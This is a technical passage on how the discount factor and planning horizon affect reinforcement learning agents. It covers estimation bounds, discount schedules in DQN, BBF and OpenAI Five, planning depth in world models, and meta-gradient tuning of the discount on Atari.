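The first part, the *discount term*, bounds the loss from planning with the wrong discount in a perfect model. It is the Tetris analysis's bound on the discount error. The rest, the *estimation term*, bounds the loss from using the estimated model at γ_train. It shrinks with more data and grows with γ_train.

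The derivation of the estimation term starts with a single policy, state and action. The model's estimate of the value after that action is an average over n samples, each between 0 and R/(1−γ_train). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far this estimate is likely to be from the true value. The logarithm appears because the limit must hold for every state, action and possibly optimal policy at once. Errors then accumulate over the horizon, which adds another factor of 1/(1−γ_train). The 2 in front accounts for errors in the estimated values of both the best policy and the chosen one.

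This example has 10 states, 2 actions, γ_eval = 0.99, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, and uses the total number of policies, 1,024, as the count. With 100,000 samples per state-action pair, the bound is as follows.

| γ_train | Discount term | Estimation term | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0 | 0.02 | 99.0 |
| 0.9 | 90.0 | 1.7 | 91.7 |
| 0.95 | 80.0 | 6.6 | 86.6 |
| 0.97 | 66.7 | 18.3 | 85.0 |
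| 0.98 | 50.0 | 41.3 | 91.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.0 | 165.0 | 165.0 |

Returns here lie between 0 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 100. After two million samples in total, a guarantee of losing no more than 85 is close to useless.

The bound's shape is more informative. If H is the effective horizon 1/(1−γ_train), the bound in this example is 100 − H + cH², where c is about 0.0165 and is proportional to 1/√n. The bound is lowest at H = 1/(2c), or about 30 steps. Quadrupling the data halves c and doubles the best horizon, until it reaches the full 100 steps at about 1.1 million samples per pair. Arumugam and colleagues put that point at about 900,000, using their much smaller policy counts.

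The bound only weakly supports the policy-counting explanation, because the number of policies appears inside a logarithm. At γ_train = 0.99, reducing that number from 1,024 to one lowers the bound from 165 to about 116. But if only one policy could ever be optimal, planning could not pick a wrong one, and the true loss from estimation would be zero. Most of the bound's growth with γ_train comes from the factor 1/(1−γ_train)², which does not depend on the number of policies.

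Counting the policies that could be optimal also fails when the agent has to estimate the rewards, since any policy could then be optimal at any discount. For this case, Jiang and colleagues prove a similar bound using *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how closely a set of functions can match random noise. This complexity rose with γ_train when averaged over 10,000 random environments, but they left proving that it must rise to later work.

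### The random-environment experiments

Jiang and colleagues then generated 1,000 environments with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to 5 of the 10 states, with random probabilities, and had an average reward drawn between 0 and 1. The evaluation discount was 0.99. For each environment, they made 1,000 data sets each of 5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories, with 10 random actions per trajectory. This gave an average of 2.5 to 25 observations per state-action pair, depending on the size of the data set. From each data set they estimated a model, including the rewards, and planned exactly in that model with eleven discounts from 0 to 0.99. They then measured the loss in the true environment, averaged over states.

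The loss was U-shaped in γ_train. More data lowered the loss and moved its minimum to a higher γ_train. Averaged over all environments, the best γ_train lay between 0.4 and 0.65 at every data size, an effective horizon of two or three steps for a problem scored over about 100. The best discount correlated positively with the amount of data in almost every environment. A related test, with known rewards and 2 to 20 samples per state-action pair, compared the policy's value in the model with its value in the real environment. The value in the model kept rising with γ_train, while the real value rose and then fell, as accuracy on new cases does when a statistical model overfits.

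Arumugam and colleagues replicated the U-shaped loss and found it much more robust than the bound. The bound also does poorly at predicting where the minimum falls. With fewer than about 110 samples per pair, it is lowest at γ_train = 0, but in the experiments, with 25 or fewer, the best average was well above that. And in the environment that Jiang and colleagues plot in detail, the average loss stayed below 5, while the bound for 2.5 samples per pair at γ_train = 0.99 exceeds 30,000. (The comparison is rough, because random trajectories do not visit all pairs equally and the agent did not know the rewards.)

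The low discount factors are also partly due to the type of environment. When each action can send the agent to any of half the states, its current action has little effect on where it will be a few steps later, so planning far ahead helps little. The experiments show that a shorter horizon can improve results when data are scarce, but the range of 0.4 to 0.65 should not be carried over to tasks where rewards are many steps away.

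Lowering the discount is one of several ways to restrict the set of policies. Arumugam and colleagues prove that the bound has the same form for any restricted set, with one term for the loss from leaving out good policies and another for the loss from misjudging those that remain. In one of their alternatives, the agent plans as if each of its actions had probability ε of being replaced by a random one, so a longer plan is less likely to be carried out as intended. Their bound on the loss from this is the same as for lowering the discount from γ_eval to γ_eval(1−ε), apart from a factor of γ_eval. In the same random environments, the loss curves for ε were almost a mirror image of those for γ_train.

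### Choosing the discount from the data

The estimated model cannot be used to choose the discount, because the policy computed with γ_eval by definition has the highest value at γ_eval in that model, however few observations the model was learned from. Jiang and colleagues therefore tried *cross-validation*, which holds back part of the data as a test.

They split the observed transitions at random into three parts. For each part in turn, they estimated a model from the other two parts and used it to plan with each candidate discount. They estimated a second model from the held-back part and used it to compute the value of each resulting policy at γ_eval. They chose the discount with the highest average value. Over 10,000 random environments, this method performed nearly as well as the best of three fixed discounts (0.3, 0.6 and 0.99) at every data size. None of the three was best at every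 size, since 0.99 did badly with few trajectories and 0.3 did badly with many.

The method is biased because a policy's value depends on the transition probabilities through a matrix inverse, so errors that average out to zero in the probabilities do not average out in the values. A model learned from a small held-back sample also often misses rare outcomes, which makes it less random than the real environment. Jiang and colleagues warn that this may make a myopic policy look good. The bias shrinks quickly with more data, but a short horizon is most useful when there is little data.

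Cross-validation makes the role of γ_train plain. The procedure scores every candidate by its value at γ_eval and keeps a short horizon only while that improves the score. With enough data, it would select the long one. (An agent that gathers data as it learns could lengthen its horizon during a single run, as some Atari agents do.)

### What a short horizon costs when the model is exact

The discount term assumes the worst about the environment. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, asked which environments make a short horizon cheap when the model has no errors. One of their bounds uses two properties. The first is κ, the largest difference in value between any two states under the best policy for γ_train. The other, written here as d, is how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state,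 from 0 if it makes no difference to 1 if two actions can lead to entirely different states. The loss is then at most

d κ (γ_eval − γ_train) / ((1−γ_eval)(1 − γ_eval(1−d))).

If d = 0, the agent has no influence over what comes next, so the loss is zero even with γ_train = 0. If d = 1 and κ is at its maximum of R/(1−γ_train), the bound reduces to the discount term, which is 90 for γ_eval = 0.99, γ_train = 0.9 and R = 1. If values differ by at most 1 between states (κ = 1), the bound drops to 9. Reducing d helps much less until d is very small. With κ = 1, the bound is still about 7.6 at d = 0.05.

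This fits the random environments, where scattered transitions keep the values of different states close together. Denis's 100-step walk is the opposite case. The reward is 0.01 per step for staying and 1 per step at the far end. With γ_train = 0.9, an agent stays put even if its model is perfect, so more data would not help. At γ_eval = 0.99, staying gives a return of 1, while walking would give 36.6.

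### When the agent cannot see the whole state

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, extend this work to agents that see only part of the state. They score policies at the Blackwell threshold, above which raising the discount factor cannot improve the plan but can still add estimation error. They also tighten the earlier bound by counting the effect of actions only in states where the short-horizon and long-horizon policies disagree.

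The experiment used 10,000 random environments, each with 10 states merged into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 distinguishable observations. The agent chose its actions from its latest observation alone. The threshold tended to fall as the number of distinguishable observations fell. With a single observation, no action changes what the agent sees, so γ = 0 gives the best policy available. A short horizon does less harm when there are fewer observations because the agent lacks the information that a longer plan would need.

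They then trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discounts from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise, with ten agents for each combination. The agents used PPO, which learns a policy directly and does not plan with a model. Without noise, agents with the highest discount balanced the pole longest. With moderate noise, some lower discounts did better, and with heavy noise none of the agents learned the task. The experiment covered only one simple task, and the result may not apply to agents with a memory, which could recover some of the information missing from a single noisy reading.

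### A limit on depth is not a discount

Many planners simulate sequences of actions from the current state, up to a fixed number of steps called the *planning depth*, rather than computing a policy for every state. Jiang and colleagues treat the depth and the discount as two versions of the same control, and some tree-search programs set the depth to the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). But a search that stops there ignores all later rewards, while a discount still gives them some weight.

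Jiang and colleagues tested planning depth on RockSample, a standard puzzle in which a simulated rover looks for valuable rocks without knowing in advance which ones are good. The planner had an exact simulator, so its errors came from UCT, a tree search that estimates the value of actions from a limited number of simulated trajectories. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 trajectories per decision, the highest reward always came at an intermediate depth within a range of 20 steps, although episodes often ran to hundreds of steps. The best depth increased with the number of trajectories. As in the random environments, better estimates justified looking further ahead, but here the estimates improved through more computation rather than more data.

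Newer planners often add a learned value function at the end of the imagined sequence. The estimated return from planning H steps ahead is then

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V(s_H),

where the model predicts the rewards and the state s_H, and V estimates everything after that. In such a planner, H does not determine how much later reward counts, which still depends on γ. It determines how much of the future the planner takes from the model and how much from the value function. In the A/B example from the start, action B pays 2 after three steps. A planner with a depth of three and no value function considers the rewards now, one step later and two steps later, so it never finds B's reward at any γ. With an accurate value function at the end, it would.

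A deeper search relies more on the model because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how small errors grow this way, and how a planner can then choose a sequence of actions that looks valuable only because the model is wrong. If each step had a 5% chance of error, a 5-step prediction would be correct 77% of the time and a 20-step prediction only 36%.

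### Depth that depends on the state

A model may be reliable in some states and useless in others, in which case no single depth is right for all of them. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the depth vary with the state. They started with a method that simulates a fixed number of steps and uses the result as a target for training the value function. Their version also learns how much model error will build up from each state over each depth, using temporal-difference learning with the one-step prediction error in place of the reward. The training target is then a weighted average over all depths, with less weight on depths expected to bring more error.

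In one test, an agent searched for a goal in a maze of four rooms, using a model that was perfect in three rooms and random in the fourth. Learning diverged when the planning depth was fixed. When the depth could vary, the agent used almost no imagined steps in the fourth room and learned faster than one without a model. Varying the depth also helped when Xiao and colleagues trained a model in an open space and then used it, unchanged, in mazes with walls.

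Variable depth did not help when the agent had to learn its model during the same run, apparently because the error estimates became outdated as the model changed. Among fixed depths of 1, 3 and 5, a depth of 1 was best in all of these tasks. Variable depth did better than the alternatives only after Xiao and colleagues switched to training the model on the half of each batch where they expected the smallest errors. The discount factor stayed the same throughout.

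### Depth in learned world models

Recent robot-control programs plan with *world models*, neural networks that compress the agent's observations into a list of numbers and predict how the list will change. *HaM-World* (2026) reports a test of planning depth, the number of steps simulated ahead, in one such program. The planner simulates sequences of actions, carries out the first action of the best sequence it finds, and plans again at the next step. It normally plans 6 steps ahead with a discount of 0.99, and a value function estimates the return after that. The test changed only the depth and kept the trained networks fixed.

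| Task | Return at depth 6 | Best depth | Return at best depth | Return at depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Cheetah Run | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 |
| Finger Spin | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 |
| Reacher Easy | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 |

Looking further ahead raised returns by 6 to 8% on two tasks, but at a depth of 20, three of the four returns were below the default. Planning at that depth also took three to five times as long. The paper's explanation is that a deeper search looks further ahead but accumulates more prediction error. That is probably part of the reason, but the task with the larger error did not have the larger loss. At 20 steps, the error was larger on Reacher Easy (14.1) than on Finger Spin (11.6), yet the return fell by 16% on Reacher Easy and by 86% on Finger Spin. Some of the loss may come from the search itself, because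 the planner had the same number of candidate sequences at every depth, and good sequences of 20 actions are harder to find than good sequences of 6.

Other world models work at greater depths. *VIGOR* (2026) compares depths of 3, 5 and 10 on finger-spinning and door-opening tasks. Learning was slower at greater depth, but all three settings eventually reached similar returns. The two results are compatible because *VIGOR* did not test depths near 20.

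A planner can perform poorly because of its objective rather than its model's prediction errors. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a world model whose planner looks 5 model steps, or 25 environment steps, ahead towards goals that are 100 environment steps away. At three times the planner's depth, the model's prediction error was still only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing would move. The paper attributes the problem to the objective that the planner uses to score imagined outcomes. Neither a more accurate model nor a shorter horizon would fix that.

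## Raising the discount during training: Atari agents and OpenAI Five

In the random environments that Jiang and colleagues tested, the best planning discount rose with the amount of data. An agent that learns while it plays keeps collecting data, so a discount that suits it at the start will probably be too low by the end. Some designers therefore start with a low discount and raise it on a schedule.

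### Why start short

The value estimates of a new network are close to meaningless. *Deep Q-learning*, a common method for Atari agents, trains a network to estimate the return from each possible action. It moves each estimate towards

r + γ × (the highest estimate for any action in the next state).

Taking the highest estimate favours actions that the network overrates, and bootstrapping passes the overestimate on to earlier states. If each step back adds an error of size e, the errors can add up to e/(1−γ), which is 20e at γ = 0.95 and 100e at γ = 0.99.

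A long horizon also brings little benefit at this stage. Each one-step update passes information about a reward back by a single step, so a reward 100 steps away affects the present estimate only after many rounds of updates. Until then, the extra weight on the future falls mostly on noise.

Starting with a low γ is risky because an agent that neglects delayed rewards may never take the actions that lead to them. It would then collect no data about those rewards, so raising γ later may not help.

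### A two percent rule for Atari

François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried a schedule on DQN, the first widely known deep Q-learning agent for Atari. They took the idea partly from studies in which children learn to wait for a larger treat only at about three to five years old. After every 250,000 steps, which they call an epoch, they set

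γ_next = 1 − 0.98(1 − γ).

This shrinks 1 − γ by 2% per epoch, so the effective horizon grows by about 2% each time. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts 1 − γ to a fifth, which takes ln 0.2 / ln 0.98, or about 80 epochs. That is 20 million steps, which is when the agents reached 0.99. Over that time the horizon grows from 20 steps to 100, or from 1.3 to 6.7 seconds of play.

The comparison agents used a discount factor of 0.99 throughout. The scores below are the best that each run reached in regular tests. The scores at 20 million steps are averages over five runs.

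| Game | 20M steps, fixed γ | 20M steps, rising γ | 50M steps, fixed γ | 50M steps, rising γ | 50M steps, rising γ and falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 7,960 | 13,031 | 12,958 | 13,997 | 14,996 |
| Seaquest | 4,072 | 6,095 | 6,150 | 6,016 | 16,124 |
| Enduro | 846 | 996 | 817 | 929 | 1,129 |
| Beam Rider | 8,699 | 9,741 | 9,606 | 10,677 | 12,473 |
| Breakout | 363 | 356 | 401 | 389 | 423 |
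| Space Invaders | – | – | 1,976 | 1,954 | 2,750 |

At 20 million steps, raising the discount during training had increased the Q*bert score by 64% but barely changed the Breakout score. All five Q*bert runs with a rising discount scored higher than all five without one, so that gain is reliable.

The Seaquest average is misleading. With γ fixed, the five runs scored between 2,941 and 4,774. With γ rising, two runs scored above 11,000 and the other three scored between 2,570 and 2,583, below the worst of the fixed runs. François-Lavet and colleagues conclude that the schedule makes learning less sensitive to the network's random starting weights, but in Seaquest it made learning more sensitive to them.

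"How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes how a low discount factor can leave an agent stuck at a mediocre score. Errors in the value estimates make an agent try odd actions, so it explores by accident. A lower discount factor removes some of those errors, and the agent can then miss parts of the game entirely. In one Seaquest example, the agent got past this after the researchers raised its rate of random actions.

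By 50 million steps, much of the advantage had disappeared. Changing γ alone raised scores by 8% to 14% on three games and lowered them by 1% to 3% on the other three. In Q*bert, the score with a fixed discount had almost reached the schedule's score at 20 million steps, so the schedule mainly saved training time in that game.

The agents in the last column also had a changing *learning rate*, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network. François-Lavet and colleagues doubled its initial value and cut it by 2% per epoch, reasoning that large adjustments do less damage while γ is low. The agents with both schedules scored highest on every game, but the table has no agent with a falling learning rate and a fixed discount, so we can't tell how much the rising discount contributed.

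The figures at 50 million steps may also come from single runs. Each cell has one number, and the first two Enduro figures are identical to those of individual runs at 20 million steps. If so, the 16,124 in Seaquest could be due in large part to luck, because the earlier runs varied widely.

The schedule also needed an upper limit on γ. When François-Lavet and colleagues let γ keep rising past 0.99, scores in Q*bert and Seaquest fell sharply and the networks badly overestimated values, even though training had started with a lower γ.

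### BBF restarts its schedule many times

Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, credit that work for the schedule in their agent, BBF. They built it for Atari 100K, a benchmark of 26 games that allows 100,000 steps per game, or about two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, BBF averaged 1.045 over the middle half of its results. The agent beat the tester on 12 of the 26 games.

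BBF makes up for scarce data by training its network eight times per step of play. This causes overfitting, so every 40,000 updates the program resets the network's last layers to random values and moves the earlier ones halfway to random values. Over the 10,000 updates after each reset, γ rises from 0.97 to 0.997, which lengthens the effective horizon from 33 steps to 333. The rise takes under a minute and a half of play, and the cycle repeats about 20 times in a run.

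During the same 10,000 updates, BBF also reduces n, the number of steps over which it adds up actual rewards before bootstrapping from an estimate. n falls from 10 to 3, and the estimate's weight, γⁿ, rises from 0.97¹⁰ (about 0.74) to 0.997³ (about 0.99). A freshly reset network therefore relies less on its own estimates than it does later.

BBF shortens the horizon again after each reset, when the network's estimates are poor, even late in the run. This fits the explanation that schedules help because of errors in the network. If scarce data were the only reason for a short horizon, γ should rise once and stay high, because a reset does not erase the recorded experience. However, Schwarzer and colleagues did not test their schedule against one that rises only once.

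They tested the schedule against a fixed discount, which did worse. On 29 other Atari games not used in the design, each component they tested, including the schedule, also improved the results. With 15 runs per setting on the original benchmark, this is better evidence than the 2015 scores, but it shows only that the schedule helps an agent that also has resets, a large network and a changing n.

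Not all later work uses a schedule. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) lists a single discount of 0.99 for its Atari 100K agent, and *AdaGamma* replaces the schedule with a learned discount.

The value of γ at which a schedule should end depends on the length of the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, agents with γ = 0.99, a horizon of 100 steps, matched a policy derived from theory when that policy took about 67 steps to finish, but did 8% worse when it took about 150.

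### How fast the horizon should grow

The Atari schedules came from trial and error. In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) derived a schedule for an agent that runs forever. The agent learns by discounted Q-learning with a discount that rises towards 1, although its performance is measured by its undiscounted average reward per step over the long run.

Let τ denote the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), and λ a policy's average reward. Dong and colleagues show that the policy's discounted return differs from λτ by at most the policy's *averaging time*, a fixed measure of how long its average reward takes to settle. Dividing the discounted return by τ therefore gives an estimate of average reward that is off by at most the averaging time divided by τ, so the maximum error shrinks as the horizon grows.

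Over T steps, the loss from looking ahead too little is at most proportional to T/τ. The loss from learning is at most proportional to τ^(3/2) × √T, up to a logarithmic factor. This second limit rises with τ because values over a longer horizon are larger and harder to estimate. The sum of the two limits is smallest when τ grows in proportion to T^(1/5). Both limits then grow as T^(4/5), more slowly than T, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero. If the agent's summary of its past leaves out something relevant, some of this loss can remain however long the horizon becomes.

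If the horizon τ equals t^(1/5), where t is the number of steps so far, it grows very slowly. Doubling it takes 32 times as much experience, and lengthening it fivefold, as the 2015 rule did in 20 million steps, takes 3,125 times as much. The agent needs 100,000 steps to reach a horizon of 10 and ten billion to reach 100. Dong and colleagues admit that this growth may be "onerously slow". They suspect that a better agent could manage with about τ³ steps, or a million for a horizon of 100, but that in some environments no agent could manage with fewer.

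Their example is a service station where each customer pays $1 on arrival. Slow service is free but may take several steps, while fast service takes one step and costs 50 cents. Customers arrive less often if any of the last dozen waited a long time. Always serving fast earns 50 cents per step, and always serving slowly earns about 9 cents. The benefit of fast service comes entirely from later customers, so an agent that counts only immediate profit will never pay for it.

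In simulations, the agent learned to improve its profits using a smoothed schedule, while two simpler programs kept choosing slow service. The version in the proof took far longer to improve. It discards everything it has learned each time the horizon grows, which simplifies the mathematics.

### OpenAI Five's schedule

In the 2018 run of OpenAI Five, γ rose from 0.998 to 0.9997, giving much longer horizons than in earlier work. The final half-life was five minutes. OpenAI compared this with the longest half-lives in two well-known papers, which were 0.5 seconds for PPO, the algorithm OpenAI Five used, and 4.4 seconds for the Atari agent Rainbow. Researchers, including those at OpenAI, had generally expected long horizons to require new methods, such as dividing a task into a hierarchy of subtasks.

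That run produced a system that could beat amateur teams. A new run began on 30 June 2018, and in April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe this later run and measure its horizon as

H = T/(1−γ),

where T is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds. This is the effective horizon in seconds. The half-life is shorter, at about 0.69H. The half-lives of 46 seconds and five minutes in the earlier run correspond to horizons of 67 seconds and 7.4 minutes.

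| Horizon H | γ | Half-life | Weight of a reward ten minutes away | Where Berner and colleagues used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.99778 | 42 seconds | 0.00005 | Start of the main run |
| 3 minutes | 0.99926 | 2.1 minutes | 0.04 | Start of the second run and of the horizon experiment |
| 6 minutes | 0.99963 | 4.2 minutes | 0.19 | End of the second run |
| 12 minutes | 0.99981 | 8.3 minutes | 0.43 | Longest horizon in the experiment |
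| 14 minutes | 0.99984 | 9.7 minutes | 0.49 | End of the main run |
| 1 hour | 0.99996 | 42 minutes | 0.85 | A small test with reward only for winning or losing |

The team changed settings such as the discount when progress levelled off, rather than by a formula. It lacked the computing power to test each change separately, and Berner and colleagues do not claim that the values were the best ones. After some frantic tuning of the learning rate, the team lost two matches in August 2018 and concluded that automated systems should choose such settings in future.

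The designers also scheduled a setting called "team spirit", for much the same reason. It controlled how much each of the five networks' rewards came from the team's average instead of its own rewards. The designers wanted full sharing, but sharing makes it harder to learn which of a network's actions earned a reward, so they raised the setting from 0.3 to 1 (full sharing) during training. In short tests, no sharing worked best at the very beginning, and 0.5 worked best somewhat later. Early training therefore gave more weight to individual and near-term rewards than the designers ultimately wanted, because those rewards were easier to learn from.

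### Resuming training at longer horizons

To isolate the effect of the horizon, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued training copies of it at several horizons, including three minutes as a control. Longer horizons gave higher win rates against the original agent, with diminishing returns, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes).

They chose a skilled agent because they did not expect a beginner to plan for the long term. The experiment therefore supports using a longer horizon late in training, but it doesn't test whether raising the horizon during training is better than starting with a long one. The closest test is in the table's last row, where an agent trained with a one-hour horizon from the beginning. It learned to beat a hand-written program consistently but needed much more experience than an agent with a three-minute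 horizon and the usual rewards. Its rewards were also rare, which may have slowed it as much as the long horizon did.

For the second run in the table, the team trained a new agent from scratch with the final version of the software and raised its horizon from three minutes to six after 20 days. This agent used about a fifth of the computation and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues therefore list the main run's increase from 6 to 14 minutes among the changes that were "ultimately not important". They also expected the second agent to keep improving, partly because it had not yet reached the longer horizon. These claims are consistent if the last increase was unnecessary for beating the old agent but useful beyond that level.

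Berner and colleagues conclude from the horizon experiment that their method can learn actions that maximise rewards 6 to 12 minutes ahead. This conclusion goes somewhat further than the win rates support. Most rewards in training were for intermediate successes, such as collecting gold, killing enemies and destroying towers, and the reward for winning came only at the end. A win 20 minutes away has about 0.1% of its full weight with a three-minute horizon and 19% with a 12-minute horizon. The longer horizon may therefore have helped by bringing the training objective closer to winning, even if the agent's plans were no more elaborate.

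The rewards also contained a second discount. Players become stronger as a game goes on and earn larger rewards, so the team multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of game time. This has the same effect as lowering γ when an agent compares destroying a tower now with destroying one ten minutes later. On its own, it would give a half-life of about 14 minutes. The scaling was meant to cancel the growth in rewards, so it may not have made the agent more short-sighted overall, but how much a later success counted depended on this scaling as well as on γ.

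OpenAI Five's networks sent their experience for training in pieces of about 34 seconds, so training never connected an action directly to a reward ten minutes later. Rewards more than a few seconds after an action affected what the agent learned about it mostly through the value function. A long horizon therefore depended on accurate value estimates, which an agent has only after a good deal of training. That is a reason to raise the horizon late, even with as much data as OpenAI had.

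### What the win rates leave open about the agent

The experiment changed the discount during training and measured the win rate. It did not test how the trained agent responds to changes in a later reward, so it does not show the agent's own horizon.

OpenAI Five's style of play doesn't settle the matter. Early in training, it preferred large fights to saving up resources, and it could not recover if it fell behind. Later it avoided fights and gathered resources when it was losing. A lengthening horizon would be expected to produce this change, but the network's size, the rules of the game and several other settings changed over the same months. The final agent still used items and slow-recharging abilities more readily than human players, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. It might have had a shorter horizon than humans, or better judgement about when to use them.

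Berner and colleagues say it is often hard to tell what such an agent intends, such as whether it plans to attack a tower or is just doing as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. To find out, they trained small extra networks to predict, from the agent's internal state, whether each hero would soon help destroy a given building. In one match against Team OG, the predictions for two heroes rose as they attacked a tower, then fell to zero when opponents chased them away.

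The agent's internal state therefore contained information about what it was likely to do next. But the building predictions did not influence the agent's training, and a state can contain information about the future that the agent does not use to choose actions. For example, a car's current speed helps predict where it will be in ten seconds, whether or not that speed was chosen to reach a particular place.

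The designers chose γ throughout training, so the win rates also can't show whether the agent would have lengthened its own horizon to win more.

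## Meta-gradients: an agent that adjusts its own discount

OpenAI's engineers raised γ by hand when OpenAI Five stopped improving, and the Atari schedules followed formulas written before training began. A program can also calculate during training whether a slightly higher or lower γ would help. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) did this on 57 Atari games in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*. They used a *meta-gradient*, the derivative of later performance with respect to a setting of the learning algorithm, to move γ in the direction predicted to improve performance.

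The training program adjusts γ, and the policy network chooses only joystick moves. "Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning" describes the adjustment less exactly, saying that the agent "asks itself the question" of which return gives the best performance.

### One round of the algorithm

The program keeps two discounts. The *inner discount*, γ, is the training discount, and it changes from round to round. The *outer discount*, γ′, stays fixed, and the program uses it to test how well the last update worked. In each round the program

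1. updates the network's weights from θ to θ′, using one sample of play and the current γ,
2. scores the new weights on a separate sample of play, using γ′,
3. calculates how that score would have changed if γ had been slightly higher in step 1,
4. moves γ a little in the direction that raises the score.

Let f be the update, so that θ′ = θ + f(θ, γ), and let J′ be the outer objective, which is the score from step 2. Since γ′ is fixed, γ affects J′ only through the weights, and the chain rule gives

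dJ′/dγ = dJ′/dθ′ × dθ′/dγ.

The first factor is how much the score would change if the new weights changed, which any policy-learning algorithm already estimates. The second is how much the new weights would have differed if γ had been different. The program can calculate this because the update is an explicit formula that contains γ.

The old weights θ also depend on γ, through all the earlier updates. Including that dependence gives

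dθ′/dγ = (I + ∂f/∂θ) dθ/dγ + ∂f/∂γ,

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix ∂f/∂θ has a row and a column for every weight, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. Xu and colleagues therefore replace the whole bracket with a single number μ between 0 and 1, and keep a running total z, called a *trace*:

z′ = μz + ∂f/∂γ.

Effects of older updates fade at a rate set by μ. In the Atari runs μ was 0, so the program considered only the effect of γ on the latest update. The last step is

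γ ← γ + β × dJ′/dθ′ × z′,

where β sets how fast γ moves. (In practice the program adjusts a number x and sets γ = 1/(1+e⁻ˣ), which keeps γ between 0 and 1.)

This is a form of cross-validation, which Jiang and colleagues used to choose among several planning discounts. A meta-gradient compares the current γ only with slightly higher and lower values, but it can do so after every update.

### The A/B choice, worked through

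Recall that action A pays 1 immediately and action B pays 2 after three steps, so that B is better only if the discount is above 0.794. Let the policy choose B with probability p = 1/(1+e^(−θ)), starting from θ = 0 and therefore p = 0.5. The expected return is 1 + p(2γ³ − 1), and its derivative with respect to θ is

p(1−p)(2γ³ − 1).

At γ = 0.7, 2γ³ − 1 is −0.314. With a learning rate of 1, the inner update moves θ to −0.0785, and the chance of choosing B drops to 48%.

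The outer objective uses γ′ = 0.99, at which B is worth 1.94. The objective's derivative with respect to the new θ is 0.2496 × 0.941, or about 0.235. The derivative of the update with respect to γ is p(1−p) × 6γ² = 0.735. Multiplying the two gives about +0.17, so γ rises. The product is positive because the update moved the policy the wrong way, and a higher γ would have moved it less far.

With β = 0.1 and μ = 0, the first 13 updates include the following.

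| Update | γ during the update | Change in θ | Chance of B afterwards | Derivative for γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | −0.079 | 48.0% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.774 | −0.018 | 43.8% | 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.794 | 0.000 | 43.8% | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.839 | +0.044 | 45.5% | 0.24 |
| 11 | 0.917 | +0.135 | 53.1% | 0.30 |
| 13 | 0.977 | +0.211 | 62.4% | 0.31 |

The policy gets worse for five updates. Once γ passes 0.794, the inner update favours B and the policy recovers.

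The outer discount γ′ determines which action the outer objective gives a higher value, and each update moves γ in the direction that helps the agent learn that action faster. This need not bring γ closer to γ′. The derivative is still positive at update 13, so the next value of γ would be above 0.99. With γ′ = 0.75, the outer objective would give A the higher value, the first derivative would be about −0.03, and γ would fall. The agent would then never learn to choose B.

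Adjusting γ can help only if some value other than γ′ makes learning easier. In the example it was pointless, because training at 0.99 from the start would have favoured B immediately.

### Separating signal from noise

Xu and colleagues built a small prediction task in which a lower discount helps. The program passes through ten states in a row and takes no actions. The steps alternate between a fixed reward of 0.1 and a random reward with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The program has to predict the total reward still to come, and the outer objective evaluates its predictions with γ′ = 1.

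The five reliable rewards add up to 0.5, while the sum of the five random ones has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the total from a single run is a poor estimate of the true total. The program had a separate γ for each state, where a low value ends the sum at that state and a high value lets it continue.

Meta-gradients raised γ in the states with reliable rewards and lowered it in the noisy ones. The outer objective counted every reward in full, but the program learned faster by ignoring some of them. A lower γ helped in the same way in Tetris and in the grid worlds of Amit and colleagues, but the researchers had to find the value by trial and error.

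Xu and colleagues also tuned a second setting, λ, on a version of the same task with different states. λ controls how soon the program bootstraps. At λ = 0 it bootstraps after one step, and at λ = 1 it uses actual rewards for as long as it has them. The program learned to bootstrap in states it visited often, where its estimates were accurate, and to avoid bootstrapping elsewhere.

### Results on 57 Atari games

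The Atari agents used IMPALA, an actor-critic system in which many copies of the agent play at once and send their experience to a central learner. Each agent trained on a single game for 200 million frames. It used one γ for all states in the game, because varying γ between states had brought no significant benefit in early tests.

The table gives median scores over the 57 games, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester. In the "human starts" test, each episode begins from a position that a human player reached. In the "idle starts" test, it begins with a random number of idle moves. The column headings give the fixed γ for agents that did not adjust it, and γ′ for agents that did.

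| Adjusted during training | Human starts, 0.99 | Human starts, 0.995 | Idle starts, 0.99 | Idle starts, 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 144.4% | 211.9% | 191.8% | 257.1% |
| λ | 156.6% | 214.2% | 185.5% | 246.5% |
| γ | 233.2% | 267.9% | 280.9% | 275.5% |
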